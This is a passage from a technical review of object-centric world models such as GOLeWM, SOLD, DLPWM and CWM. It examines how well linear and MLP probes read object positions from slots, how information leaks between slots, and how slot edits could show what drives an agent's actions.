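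| Slot | Mask covers | Variance | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Background | 0.01 | 0.676 / 0.966 | 0.884 / 0.986 | 0.397 / 0.897 |
| 1 | Pusher | 58.86 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.526 / 0.669 |
| 2 | Part of the block | 6.81 | 0.915 / 0.967 | 0.963 / 0.984 | 0.677 / 0.839 |
| 3 | Block | 100.84 | 0.688 / 0.708 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.934 / 0.976 |

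The variance column adds up how much each of a slot's 128 numbers varies from frame to frame.

A small difference between high correlations can mean a large difference in error. If a probe's readouts have no systematic offset or scaling error, their typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the true positions. For balls spread evenly over a table 60 cm wide, an r of 0.999 means an error of about 0.8 cm, and an r of 0.873 means 8.4 cm. Slot 1 therefore gives the pusher's position precisely but the block's only roughly.

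Run 1 looks similar, with one slot for the pusher and another for the block. In run 3, however, a linear probe on slot 3 read the pusher at 0.996 and the block at 0.998. The same slot gave the best readout of the angle, at 0.908. The model therefore doesn't always keep each object in a separate slot, even though every readout was accurate.

### Why the background slot can reveal the pusher

The scores for slot 0 are surprising, since the slot covers the background and hardly varies. A likely explanation is that objects hide part of the background. Suppose slot 0 encodes the average position of the visible floor, which extends from 0 to 10, and the pusher hides 1% of it. When the pusher moves from 1 to 9, the average shifts from 5.04 to 4.96. This is about a hundredth of the distance the pusher moves, but a probe can multiply the change by 99 and recover the pusher's position exactly.

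The Two-Room results fit this explanation. Only the agent moves in that task, so its position can't be inferred from other objects. The slot that didn't hold the agent had a variance below 0.01 in all three runs, yet linear probes read the agent's position from it at 0.794, 0.876 and 0.950, which is clear evidence of leakage between slots.

The linear probes probably understate what slot 0 contains, because they used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and Donninelli and Panizon didn't rescale the slots first. A slot that hardly varies needs large weights. If the penalty of 1.0 applies to the sum of squared errors, as in common software, then for n training frames and a direction in the slot with variance v, the penalty multiplies the weight by

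nv / (nv + 1)

With 2,800 frames and a variance of 10, this factor is practically 1. With a variance of 0.0001, it is 0.28/1.28 = 0.22, so the probe makes little use of that direction. The MLPs did not have this problem because their inputs were rescaled to equal variance. The rise from 0.676 to 0.966 for the pusher may therefore come more from the rescaling than from the MLP's ability to learn nonlinear relationships. A linear probe on rescaled slots would show how much each contributes.

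GOLeWM's planning cost compares a predicted state with the goal by adding up squared differences over all slots. Slots 1 and 3 account for 95.9% of the total variance and slot 0 for less than 0.01%, so information in slot 0 has almost no effect on the planning cost. A probe that rescales its inputs can still find such information.

### Leakage or correlated positions?

A slot can score high for the wrong object without leakage if the two objects' positions are correlated. In PushT, the pusher is often near the block, so the position of one helps predict the position of the other. Suppose the block's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the pusher's offset from the block varies independently by the same amount. The correlation between the two positions is then 10/√(10² + 10²) = 0.71. A slot that encoded only the pusher's position could therefore give a readout of the block's position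 with an r of 0.71.

Donninelli and Panizon don't report this correlation for the PushT frames, but their results suggest an upper limit. Slot 3 encodes the block's position almost perfectly, so a linear probe on it should predict the pusher's position at least as well as the correlation allows, and it reaches only 0.688. If slot 1 encoded only the pusher's position, a probe on it should predict the block's position about equally well. It reaches 0.873, which suggests that slot 1 also encodes information about the block. The limit is approximate because the relationship between the positions may not be linear.

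A comparison between runs supports the same conclusion. Reading the block's state from the pusher's slot scores 0.794 in run 1 and 0.873 in run 2. Both runs used the same data, so at least part of the higher score must come from the slot. Reading the pusher's state from the block's slot scores 0.682 in run 1 and 0.688 in run 2, and an MLP adds only 0.01 to 0.02. These scores may come entirely from the correlation between the two objects, in which case the block's slot contains little or nothing extra about the pusher.

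Information about the block can enter slot 1 through the image features. Each feature in GOLeWM depends on a 25 × 25 pixel patch of a 192 × 192 image, so when the pusher touches the block, the features around the pusher also contain part of the block's edge. Nothing in GOLeWM's training penalizes slot 1 for keeping this information. Donninelli and Panizon themselves note that a slot can focus on one object and still encode another.

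The choice of frames is a smaller concern. All 4,000 came from GOLeWM's training data, so the scores don't show how readable the slots are in unfamiliar scenes. Near-duplicate frames inflated the scores when Zhang and colleagues first probed velocity, but they are unlikely to have done so here. Maes and colleagues describe the PushT data as 20,000 episodes averaging 196 steps. If GOLeWM used the same data, fewer than 1% of the test frames were within five steps of a frame used to train the probe.

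### The scene vector and the block's angle

Joining all four slots into one vector of 512 numbers makes it possible to compare them with representations of the whole scene. GOLeWM's scores are again from run 2, with the linear probe first:

| | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, all slots joined | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.939 / 0.963 |
| GOLeWM, scene vector | 0.983 / 0.995 | 0.992 / 0.998 | 0.850 / 0.897 |
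| LeWM | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
| DINO-WM | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

With linear probes, the joined slots are best on both positions, and they beat GOLeWM's scene vector on all three properties in every run. DINO-WM is best on the angle, at 0.979. Maes and colleagues suggest that its frozen vision network, DINOv2, benefits from training on about 124 million images. With MLP probes, the slots' advantage on position almost disappears, and LeWM's single vector is better than GOLeWM's slots on the angle.

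Donninelli and Panizon represented the angle as a single number, which makes it a difficult target for a linear probe. Angles of 1° and 359° are almost the same orientation but far apart as numbers. Even if a slot encoded the sine and cosine of the angle perfectly and all angles were equally common, the best linear readout of the angle from them would have an r of only √6/π ≈ 0.78. Probing for the sine and cosine instead would avoid this problem.

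Results for other models are another reason not to rely on linear scores for the angle. With a linear probe, Zhao and colleagues got 0.884 for Sub-JEPA and 0.902 for LeWM, but with an MLP the two were nearly equal, at 0.990 and 0.989. They suspect that Sub-JEPA's training divides the angle among several parts of the vector. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) also reports that LeWM scores higher on the angle than the paper's own model with a linear probe, but lower with an MLP.

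GOLeWM's MLP scores are probably too low. The joined slots contain everything in slot 3, so an ideal probe would do at least as well with them as with slot 3 alone. But the MLP reached 0.963 with the joined slots and 0.976 with slot 3. It had 512 inputs and, after Donninelli and Panizon set some frames aside for validation, only 2,380 training frames. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), which also follows LeWM's procedure, uses 50,000 training examples and a ridge penalty of one millionth. Differences of a few hundredths between papers may therefore come from the probes.

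Readouts with a high r can also have large errors. With a linear probe for the pusher's position, Maes and colleagues report nearly the same r for DINO-WM (0.977) and LeWM (0.974), but mean squared errors of 1.888 and 0.052. These errors appear to be on a scale where always guessing the average position would score about 1. DINO-WM's readouts therefore followed the pusher's movements closely but had a larger error than a constant guess. Donninelli and Panizon report only r for GOLeWM, so it is unclear how far its readouts are from the true positions.

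### Holding an object and holding only that object

A slot can hold information about objects other than its own. In run 2, slot 1 holds the pusher and some information about the block. Someone who only wants the pusher's position can ignore the extra information, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what a prediction depends on. For example, replacing slot 1 with the same slot from another image would change the pusher and might also change what the model predicts for the block.

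*Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) already measured the two things separately, as slot accuracy and compactness. Slot accuracy is how well linear probes read object positions from all the slots joined together, and it can be perfect even if every slot mixes all the objects. Compactness uses the probe's weights to test whether the information about an object comes from one slot or several.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, give a formal definition. Let zₖ be the true properties of object k, and let ẑⱼ be slot j as the model computes it. The model achieves slot identifiability if every object k has its own slot j such that, in all scenes,

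ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

where hₖ is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Since the function has an inverse, the slot contains everything about its object. Since its only input is zₖ, the slot contains nothing else. The function may still mix properties of the same object, so a slot with the numbers c + h and c − h for color c and shape h is allowed. A slot with the positions of both the red ball and the blue ball is not.

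Brady and colleagues prove that a model can achieve this without labels under certain conditions. Each pixel must depend on at most one object, and the parts of an object must share information, as the two halves of a ball share its color. The model must reconstruct images perfectly, and each pixel its decoder produces must depend on at most one slot. Each slot must contain exactly as many numbers as an object has properties.

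The proof depends on the slots' limited capacity. Suppose each of two balls has three properties and each of two slots stores three numbers. Slot 1 would need more than three numbers to draw all of the red ball and part of the blue one. If it draws only part of each ball, slot 2 has to draw the rest. Both slots would then have to store the information that the parts of a ball share, such as its color, and six numbers would not be enough. The slots can therefore draw both balls only if each slot draws a different one.

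GOLeWM is far from meeting these conditions. It has no decoder. Its four slots hold 512 numbers in total, but five numbers are enough to describe the pusher's position and the block's position and angle, so slot 1 has plenty of room for a copy of the block's position.

To measure how close a model comes, Brady and colleagues use a slot identifiability score:

S = S₁ − S₂

S₁ is the R² for predicting each object's properties from its matched slot. S₂ is the highest R² for predicting any other object's properties from that same slot. For properties with a few possible values, accuracy replaces R². A perfect model scores 1 if the objects' properties are independent.

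Squaring Donninelli and Panizon's linear scores for position gives a rough version of this score for GOLeWM:

| Run | Pusher's slot: pusher, block | Block's slot: block, pusher | Rough S | PushT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999, 0.794 | 0.999, 0.682 | 0.45 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 0.999, 0.873 | 0.999, 0.688 | 0.38 | 93.3% |
| 3 | 0.996, 0.998 | 0.994, 0.803 | 0.17 | 98.3% |

In run 3, the best one-to-one assignment matches slot 3 to the pusher and slot 2 to the block. The slots mix the objects most in this run, which also has the highest planning success. Three runs are too few to establish a relationship between mixing and planning success, but they show that GOLeWM can plan well on PushT without well-separated slots.

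These rough scores are lower than they should be, because correlated positions raise S₂ even when the slots are perfect. Brady and colleagues correct for this in their image experiments. They train the same kind of readout on the objects' true properties, measure how well one object's properties predict another's, and rescale both S₁ and S₂ by this baseline. This correction would be easy to apply to PushT, since the simulator provides the true positions.

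Brady and colleagues also found leakage in earlier slot models. They trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes, using 16 numbers per slot to encode five properties. S₂ was above zero in all three models, even in training runs with a high S₁. They suggest that the decoders ignore the extra information, which would explain why masks can look clean even when slots mix information from different objects.

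Training a model to avoid leakage is harder than measuring the leakage. Brady and colleagues propose penalizing pixels that depend on more than one slot, but Kori, Locatello and colleagues estimate in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (2024) that this penalty needs at least 125 GB of memory for a network with only 500,000 parameters. They instead assume that the slots follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. This gives a different guarantee, mainly that separate training runs arrive at the same slots, apart from their order and a linear transformation.

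Donninelli and Panizon suggest replacing SIGReg on the scene vector with a similar loss on the slots, to encourage each slot to specialize. If this loss made the numbers in different slots uncorrelated, linear probes could no longer read the same position accurately from two slots. They have not yet tested the idea.

### Encoded slots and planned futures

All the probe results are for slots that GOLeWM computed from real images. Donninelli and Panizon report no probes on predicted slots, which a person would need to read to inspect a plan. They also didn't probe for velocity, which generally can't be read from slots encoded from separate images.

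Predicted slots may drift from encoded ones. Unlike SlotFormer, GOLeWM trains its slot predictor only on slots from real frames, but during planning the predictor runs on its own output for up to five steps. GOLeWM's high success rates suggest that the drift is small in the directions that dominate the planning cost, but they provide no evidence about directions with little variance.

The training loss makes slot 0 especially unreliable in rollouts. GOLeWM divides the prediction errors of all slots by the same average variance, so an error counts by its absolute size. If the predictor always output the average value of slot 0, the added error would be less than 0.01% of the total variance. Training would hardly penalize this, but the prediction would lose everything an MLP can read from slot 0 in a real frame. A readout from a predicted slot is safer if the slot varies a lot, as slots 1 and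 3 do in run 2.

Leakage could even help check a rollout. In run 3, linear probes read the block's position from both slot 2 and slot 3 with r above 0.99. One could compare the two readouts in a predicted frame without knowing the block's true position. If they disagreed much more than they do in real frames, at least one would have to be wrong.

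## Object-centric agents: slots that drive actions and slots disturbed by contact

A probe can read an object's position from a slot that has no effect on what an agent does. GOLeWM's probes did not rule this out, because they tested what each slot contains, not which slots influence the chosen actions. Researchers can examine this influence more closely in agents that learn their behavior from slots. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent on simulated robot tasks.

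### How actions enter SOLD's slots

SOLD gets its slots from SAVi, which Mosbach and colleagues first trained on about a million frames of random robot movements. Each action has four numbers, three for the direction in which the robot's hand should move and one for opening or closing the gripper. A Transformer predicts the next slots from all past slots and actions. In some of its attention steps, each slot draws on the other slots in the same frame, so the effect of a push can pass from the arm to a block. In others, each slot draws only on its own history.

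No label links an action to a slot, so in the ball scene the model would have to learn that "move the finger right" changes the finger's slot at once, and the red ball's slot only when the finger touches the ball. A model can predict accurately without learning this. In a synthetic test in *Do-JEPA* (2026), the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action enters the scene. Another model, which limited where an action could enter, sent every action into an irrelevant slot. One could check SOLD by predicting two futures from the same slots, one with a push and one without, and seeing which decoded objects differ first.

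SOLD learns its behavior inside such predicted futures. An actor network chooses actions for 15 steps, the Transformer predicts the resulting slots, a reward network scores each step, and a critic network estimates later rewards. The actor, reward and critic networks each turn a set of slots into a single output. They use an extra vector, the output token, to gather information from present and past slots through attention. A small MLP then converts the token into an action, a reward or a value.

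In the real task, the actor chooses each action directly from the slots so far, without searching for a plan. Anyone who wants to inspect a plan has to generate one by running the actor and the Transformer forward together, as in training.

The reward network could even serve as a readout. In the tasks where the hand has to reach a target, the true reward depends only on the distance d between the two, in meters:

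r = exp(−20d), so d = −ln(r) / 20

A predicted reward of 0.37 therefore means a predicted distance of 5 cm. This conversion works only at close range. At 30 cm the true reward is 0.0025, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted reward makes the distance meaningless. The readout gives only the distance between two objects, not the position of either. Mosbach and colleagues do not use the reward in this way.

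### Where slots improved SOLD's behavior

Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on eight tasks. The robot had to reach a sphere, push a block to a goal, or pick a block up and carry it to one. In the "specific" tasks, the target has a known color. In the "distinct" tasks, it is the object whose color differs from all the others. An attempt succeeds if the final distance is under 5 cm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are strong agents whose world models represent the whole scene in one vector. The success rates, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

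| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD's design without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: reach | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Specific: reach the reddest | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 91.1 |
| Specific: push | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Specific: pick | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Distinct: reach | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Distinct: reach, with groups of colors | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
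| Distinct: push | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
| Distinct: pick | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

Slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects. DreamerV3 was better at pushing and picking up a block of a known color, so slots gave no clear advantage in handling objects when no comparison was needed. The last row is uncertain because SOLD's success had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs.

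The version without slots did much worse than SOLD, despite having about five times as many parameters. But the lack of slots can't be the only reason it reached just 22.9% on the specific picking task, because DreamerV3, which also has no slots, reached 96.7%.

With three to five objects in the scene of each distinct task, an agent that ignored color would choose the right object at most a third of the time. SOLD's score of 91.8% therefore means that color information from the slots must have influenced its actions, which a color probe could not have established. The score doesn't show which slot the information came from.

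### Attention maps and decoded rollouts

To see which objects the actor relies on, Mosbach and colleagues combined the attention weights from all the actor's layers and colored each slot's mask by the attention it received. In a pushing task, the actor attended mainly to the robot and the green cube it had to push, and ignored the other blocks. A red sphere marked the goal. After the sphere had been out of sight for 15 steps, the actor still attended to the sphere's slot from the last frame in which it was visible. This is a hint that the actor relies on a remembered goal.

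A slot's attention weight can still differ from its influence on the action. Suppose slot 1 has an attention weight of 0.9, slot 2 has a weight of 0.1, and the action is the weighted sum of their values. If slot 1's value is always 3 while slot 2's ranges from −10 to 10, every change in the action comes from slot 2.

SOLD predicted 50 future frames from a single starting frame. In the decoded examples, the arm and blocks move accurately and stay in separate slots, and a hidden target stays in the right place. A single image doesn't show velocity, but one frame is probably enough here because the scenes begin at rest.

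Mosbach and colleagues argue that the sharp masks show each slot isolating information about its own object. The masks can't establish this, as the leakage between slots in GOLeWM shows. In two further tasks, SOLD also put an object's shadow in the same slot as the object, so the mask extends past the object and its center shifts toward the shadow. Mosbach and colleagues report no position errors or property probes, so the accuracy of the rollouts in centimeters is unknown.

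When Mosbach and colleagues froze SAVi after its first training, a lifted block dissolved in the decoded images. Random movements rarely lift a block, so SAVi's training data had included few examples of one in the air. SOLD avoids this problem by continuing to train SAVi along with the agent. However, the slots then keep changing, so a probe trained early may become inaccurate later.

SOLD also predicts only one future for each sequence of actions. Mosbach and colleagues (*SOLD*, 2024 preprint) call this a drawback in unpredictable environments and add that scaling SAVi to complex real-world data remains difficult.

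### Predicting the action from each slot

*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) probed slots for actions instead of object properties. The goal was to learn behavior from videos without labels for the robot's actions. The work builds on LAPO, a method in which one network infers a "latent action" from two successive frames and another uses it to predict the second frame from the first. A policy learns to imitate the latent actions, then learns how they correspond to real commands from a few demonstrations with true actions. Moving backgrounds disrupt this method because the latent action may describe the background instead of the robot.

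Klepach and colleagues therefore limited the method to relevant slots. They used VideoSAUR with a learned starting value for each slot, so that a given slot holds similar content in every video. For each slot, they reduced the vector to its main directions of variation and trained a linear probe to predict the true action in a few labeled demonstrations. They kept the slot whose probe had the lowest error on held-out data.

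They examined the choice of slots most closely in a task where a robot arm has to put a ball through a hoop while a video plays in the background. With up to eight slots, one slot predicted the actions far better than the rest. With more than eight, two slots stood out, and joining them worked better than using either alone. The probe's ranking also agreed with the final results, since in the tests with four and 15 slots, only policies trained with the top-ranked slots had any success.

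Across four robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, the policies reached 48% of the success rate of a policy trained on every true action. The original method reached 31% with the same backgrounds and 65% without them, so choosing slots recovered half of the drop caused by the backgrounds.

An action probe is closer to a test of use than a position probe is. Suppose an expert pushes the red ball toward a goal at 20 cm, and the strength of each push depends on the distance left:

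push = (20 − red position) / 2

If the blue ball lies at random places, a position probe can be perfect on both balls' slots, but a probe for the push will succeed only on the red ball's slot. The push probe therefore shows which ball matters for the task. Training a policy with each slot also tests whether the slot's information is good enough to act on.

The policy settings that Klepach and colleagues list include an image encoder, so the finished policy apparently acts from camera images. The slots determine which latent actions it learns to imitate, but they may play no part when it runs. If so, the experiment shows which slots are useful for training but not which ones a working agent uses.

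In the robot-arm tasks, the best slot also held more than one object, because VideoSAUR put the arm and the objects the arm handled into one slot, even when there were more slots than objects. Klepach and colleagues suggest that the videos were too similar for the model to learn to separate things that move together. The success of one slot is less surprising if that slot contains nearly everything relevant. The grouping also means that the ball has no slot of its own from which a person could read its properties.

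### What an edit to one slot would add

Even a perfect action probe can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Suppose the blue ball is always 5 cm to the right of the red one in the demonstrations. Two policies then behave identically on all of them:

policy 1: push = (20 − red position) / 2

policy 2: push = (25 − blue position) / 2

With the balls at 10 and 15 cm, both policies push with strength 5, and an action probe succeeds on both slots with either policy. If we change only the blue ball's slot, so that it represents a ball at 19 cm, policy 1 still pushes with strength 5, but policy 2 pushes with strength 3. This shows that policy 2 uses the blue ball's position and policy 1 uses the other ball's.

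Making the edit takes some care. If a linear probe with weights w reads the position from slot s, the smallest change that moves the readout by δ is

new s = s + δw / ‖w‖²

But the edited slot may be unlike any real slot. In the earlier example, both numbers in the slot equal the ball's position. Using the probe that reads only s₁ to move the ball from 10 to 14 cm gives (14, 10), which never occurs in a real frame. The probe that averages s₁ and s₂ gives (14, 14), which does occur. With a simulator, it would be safer to move the ball in the simulated scene, encode the new image, and copy only that ball's slot into the original set.

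A lack of effect would be hard to interpret if another slot held a copy of the information. Copies are common when a model has too many slots. Klepach and colleagues found only seven distinct slots in a model with 15.

No published study appears to have edited one object's slot in this way and measured how an agent's actions changed. Majellaro and colleagues swapped parts of slots between objects, but looked at decoded images. C-JEPA hides slots during training, which differs from editing them. Nam and colleagues describe hiding a slot as an intervention on what the predictor can observe, and *Do-JEPA* adds that it doesn't change what happens in the world.

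The closest experiments edit representations without slots. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies a world model of two moving objects whose hidden state has 192 numbers. The experimenters edit the state to change one object's velocity, run the model forward, and compare the result with a simulation that has the same velocity change. This design would suit slots well, since the simulation shows what should happen to both the edited object and the other one.

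*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests how editing an agent's internal state affects its behavior. In a box-pushing game, the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. The experimenters add vectors that mark squares on the short route as ones the agent will never step on, and others that direct it toward the long route, then check which route it takes. For a slot-based agent, one could similarly edit the blue ball's slot to place the ball in the robot's path and see whether the robot goes around it.

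A third approach changes the environment instead of the representation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents with object-based inputs on altered versions of Atari games. These inputs made agents more robust mainly to changes in how the games looked. When the rules of motion changed, the agents still showed signs of relying on shortcuts. This kind of test can show that an agent relies on the wrong thing, but not which slot is responsible.

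### Keeping motion and appearance apart

Edits and readouts are easier if a known part of each object's vector holds its position. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Lippe and Magliacane, 2025) presents FIOC-WM, an agent that divides each slot's state into a dynamic part for properties like position and velocity and a static part for properties like color and shape. One loss penalizes changes in the static part between frames, and another makes the static parts of different objects differ. A recurrent network computes the dynamic part, so that part can accumulate evidence of motion over several frames.

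Feng and colleagues tested the division with linear probes for position, velocity, color and shape in a world of flat moving shapes. They compared FIOC-WM with the original DINOv2 image features and with slots made from those features. The slots generally gave better readouts of position and velocity than the original features but worse ones of color and shape, so grouping features into slots can make some properties harder to read. Separating the static part removed this disadvantage, and FIOC-WM had the lowest errors overall. The velocity result is encouraging because slots are so rarely tested directly for velocity, but it comes from a very simple world.

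The separation makes slots easier to read, but it had only a small effect on the agent's success. On a set of household robot tasks, removing it lowered success from 81% to 77%, while removing the model of which objects interact lowered it to 63%.

### DLPWM: object positions without a probe

Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, went further and gave position its own variables. In their world model, DLPWM, each object's vector contains a position in the image, a depth, a scale, a transparency and a set of numbers for visual appearance. The decoder uses the position to place the object in the image, so one can read it without a probe, but one still has to know which vector holds which object.

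They expected that keeping these properties apart would help an agent deal with new combinations of shape and color. They compared DLPWM with DreamerV3 on lifting a cube and on lifting objects in the "Generalization Arena", which has cubes, rings and L-shaped pieces in three colors. Training used seven combinations of shape and color, and two new ones served as a test. The scores are LPIPS, the measure of visible differences between images, where lower is better. Predictions cover 15 steps:

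| | Reconstruction, DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, DLPWM | Prediction, DreamerV3 | DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Arena, known combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Arena, new combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructed images better in all three cases and predicted them about as well. New combinations caused it no trouble.

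Its policies did worse than DreamerV3's, despite the model's good images and explicit positions. On the cube task, they learned within about 100,000 steps to reach the cube, but then had difficulty grasping and lifting it. Ferraro and colleagues tried two different networks for combining the objects' vectors, one of them modeled on SOLD's, and both had the same problem.

### Readouts that change before contact

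To find out what went wrong, Ferraro and colleagues looked at how the object vectors changed around the 39 moments in ten episodes when the arm touched the object. The values for position, scale and appearance should change only after contact, when the arm can move the object. On average, they began to shift up to ten frames before contact, as the arm approached.

A bad readout in these frames is especially misleading for a person inspecting a plan. If a block lies still at 20 cm but the readout slides to 22 cm over the ten frames before the gripper arrives, the person sees the block move away untouched. They could think the model predicts that the robot will miss, or that it will push the block earlier. At contact, the real movement starts from a wrong position, so the direction and strength of the push are also hard to judge.

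Averaging the error over a whole episode would hide the problem. If the readout is off by 1 cm on average during those ten frames and perfect in the other 190, the average error is 0.05 cm. Scoring the frames around contact separately would be more informative.

When a model has an explicit position variable, we know where to read the position, but the value can still be wrong in this way because the encoder has to infer it from an image. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to keep clear boundaries between objects that touch. The approaching arm may also hide part of the object from the camera, which would shift the center of the visible part. Their analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

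Some of the early shift could be real movement, because the episodes average almost four contacts each. If the arm touches a block, loses contact and touches it again six frames later, the frames before the second contact include movement caused by the first. Repeating the analysis with only the first contact in each episode would remove this ambiguity.

Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a moving average of each object's vector alongside the current one, and optionally the latest change as well. In simple form, the average is

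average at t = α × average at t−1 + (1 − α) × value at t

With α = 0.8, an error of 2 cm that lasts one frame moves the average by only 0.4 cm. The same error lasting ten frames moves it by almost 1.8 cm, so smoothing would do little against a lasting shift. The average also lags behind real movement, ending up 4 cm behind a block that is pushed steadily at 1 cm per frame. This lag is a good reason to keep the current value as well, as they propose, and a person reading the display would need both. They have not yet tested the idea.

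The evidence that these shifts cause the poor policies is weak. Each result comes from two training runs, and Ferraro and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis. They didn't examine how DreamerV3's single vector behaves near contact, so that vector might shift just as much without harming the policy. SOLD's 85.8% on picking up blocks of a known color shows that an agent with slots can learn to grasp, although its tasks and training were different.

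DLPWM's explicit variables would make a direct test fairly simple. In the frames before the first contact, one could overwrite the object's position and scale with their earlier values, which should still be correct because nothing has touched the object. If the policy then grasped more reliably, the disturbed values would be at least part of the cause of the failed grasps. If it still failed, the shift in appearance or something else in the agent would have to explain the difference.

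## World models without slots: can single objects still be read?

DreamerV3 stores the whole scene in one vector, yet it lifted cubes better than DLPWM, so an agent can evidently act on an object that has no vector of its own. To inspect a prediction, a person still has to find the object in that shared vector. *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such vectors separate objects.

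They used five sets of videos: cubes pushed around on a grid, a simulation of three interacting bodies, four flat shapes (Multi-dSprites), five simulated cubes in 3D, and MOVi-A, where the number and kind of objects vary. Their model without slots, CWM, encodes each frame as a vector z of 50 numbers, or 500 for the two 3D datasets. It predicts the next vector ẑ and minimizes

loss = ‖z′ − ẑ‖² + max(0, λ − ‖z⁻ − ẑ‖²)

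Here z′ is the encoding of the true next frame, z⁻ is the encoding of some other frame, and λ is a fixed margin. The second term keeps the model from giving every frame the same vector. The loss has no term specific to objects.

### Naming the object that changed

Saanum and colleagues measured separation using pairs of images that differ in only one object. They encoded both images and took the element-wise absolute difference between the two vectors. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the changed object from these differences, and used its accuracy on held-out pairs as the score.

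Objects don't need separate numbers to score well. Suppose the vector for the two balls on the table has only two numbers, where r and b are the positions of the red and blue ball in centimeters:

z₁ = r + 0.2b and z₂ = 0.2r + b

With the red ball at 10 and the blue ball at 20, the vector is (14, 22).

| Change | New vector | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball moves from 10 to 13 | (17, 22.6) | (3, 0.6) |
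| Blue ball moves from 20 to 18 | (13.6, 20) | (0.4, 2) |

Both numbers change when either ball moves, but z₁ always changes more than z₂ when the red ball moves, and less when the blue ball moves. The rule "red if the first difference is larger" therefore always identifies which ball moved.

With the largest training sets, CWM's accuracy was close to 100% for the grid cubes and the three bodies, and around 70% in the other three datasets. In those three, guessing would be right 25% of the time for the four flat shapes and 20% for the five cubes. Untrained encoders did only slightly better than guessing.

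Learning to predict accounted for most of the difference. A contrastive model trained only to match single frames with randomly altered copies of themselves stayed close to chance, even though it was trained on the same images. Models trained to reconstruct images also generally separated objects better if they had to predict the next frame. One likely reason is that a model can recognize a frame by any mixture of its contents, whereas predicting the effect of a push is easier if each object changes the vector in its own regular way.

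### What the score says about position and color

The classifier identifies an object but not its position or color. In the example above, position is also easy to recover, since r = (z₁ − 0.2z₂)/0.96, but this isn't always the case. For example, z₁ could record only whether the red cube is on an odd or even square of the grid, and z₂ could do the same for the blue cube. If every move is one square, the classifier is perfect, but no probe can tell square 2 from square 8.

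The score can also underestimate how well positions can be read. If z₁ = r + b and z₂ = r − b, moving either ball by 3 cm gives the absolute difference (3, 3), so the classifier can only guess, because the two changes differ only in sign. Yet a linear probe recovers the red ball's position exactly, as (z₁ + z₂)/2. Position readouts could therefore be much better or much worse than one would expect from an accuracy of 70% on MOVi-A.

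The evidence for the grid cubes is more direct. Saanum and colleagues froze CWM's encoder and trained a slot decoder to redraw each frame from its vector as a sum of separate objects. The decoder reproduced the scenes accurately and drew the cubes individually, so the vector must contain their positions and colors. But the decoder is a strong probe and may have done much of the separating itself. Saanum and colleagues show its output as pictures, and only for this simplest kind of scene.

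### Overlapping codes

CWM never gave the objects fully separate sets of numbers. Saanum and colleagues suggest that this overlap helps the model generalize, because the same action then has similar effects on the vector whichever object it applies to. In the two-number example, pushing the red ball 3 cm changes the vector by (3, 0.6), and pushing the blue ball 3 cm changes it by (0.6, 3). The cosine similarity of these changes is 0.38, whereas it would be 0 if each ball had its own number.

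In the trained CWM, changes caused by the same action on different objects were almost as similar as changes to the same object. In the trained C-SWM, a comparable model with slots, changes caused by the same action on different objects were much less similar.

This is weak evidence that slots hinder generalization. Two changes in different slots have a similarity of 0 when the slots are joined into one vector, even if the changes within the slots are identical. But slot models usually share what they learn between objects by applying the same prediction function to every slot. Saanum and colleagues hypothesize that models with more overlap generalize better, but they didn't test this.

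Overlap makes the prediction harder to read, because a mistake about the red ball can make the blue ball appear to move too. For example, if the model predicts z₁ too high by 1, the red ball's readout moves by 1.04 cm and the blue ball's by −0.21 cm.

### A weak rival and a generous score

CWM predicted the future about as well as C-SWM, and sometimes better. The models predicted ten steps ahead, or three for the 3D scenes. There were 1,000 test sequences, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the vector of the true final frame than to those of the other sequences.

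*Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced C-SWM before Slot Attention existed. C-SWM represents a scene as a set of object vectors, or slots. A convolutional network produces a fixed number of feature maps, each meant to respond to one object, and a shared MLP turns each map into a vector. Unlike in Slot Attention, the slots do not compete for parts of the image. A graph neural network then predicts how the objects change by passing messages between pairs of them.

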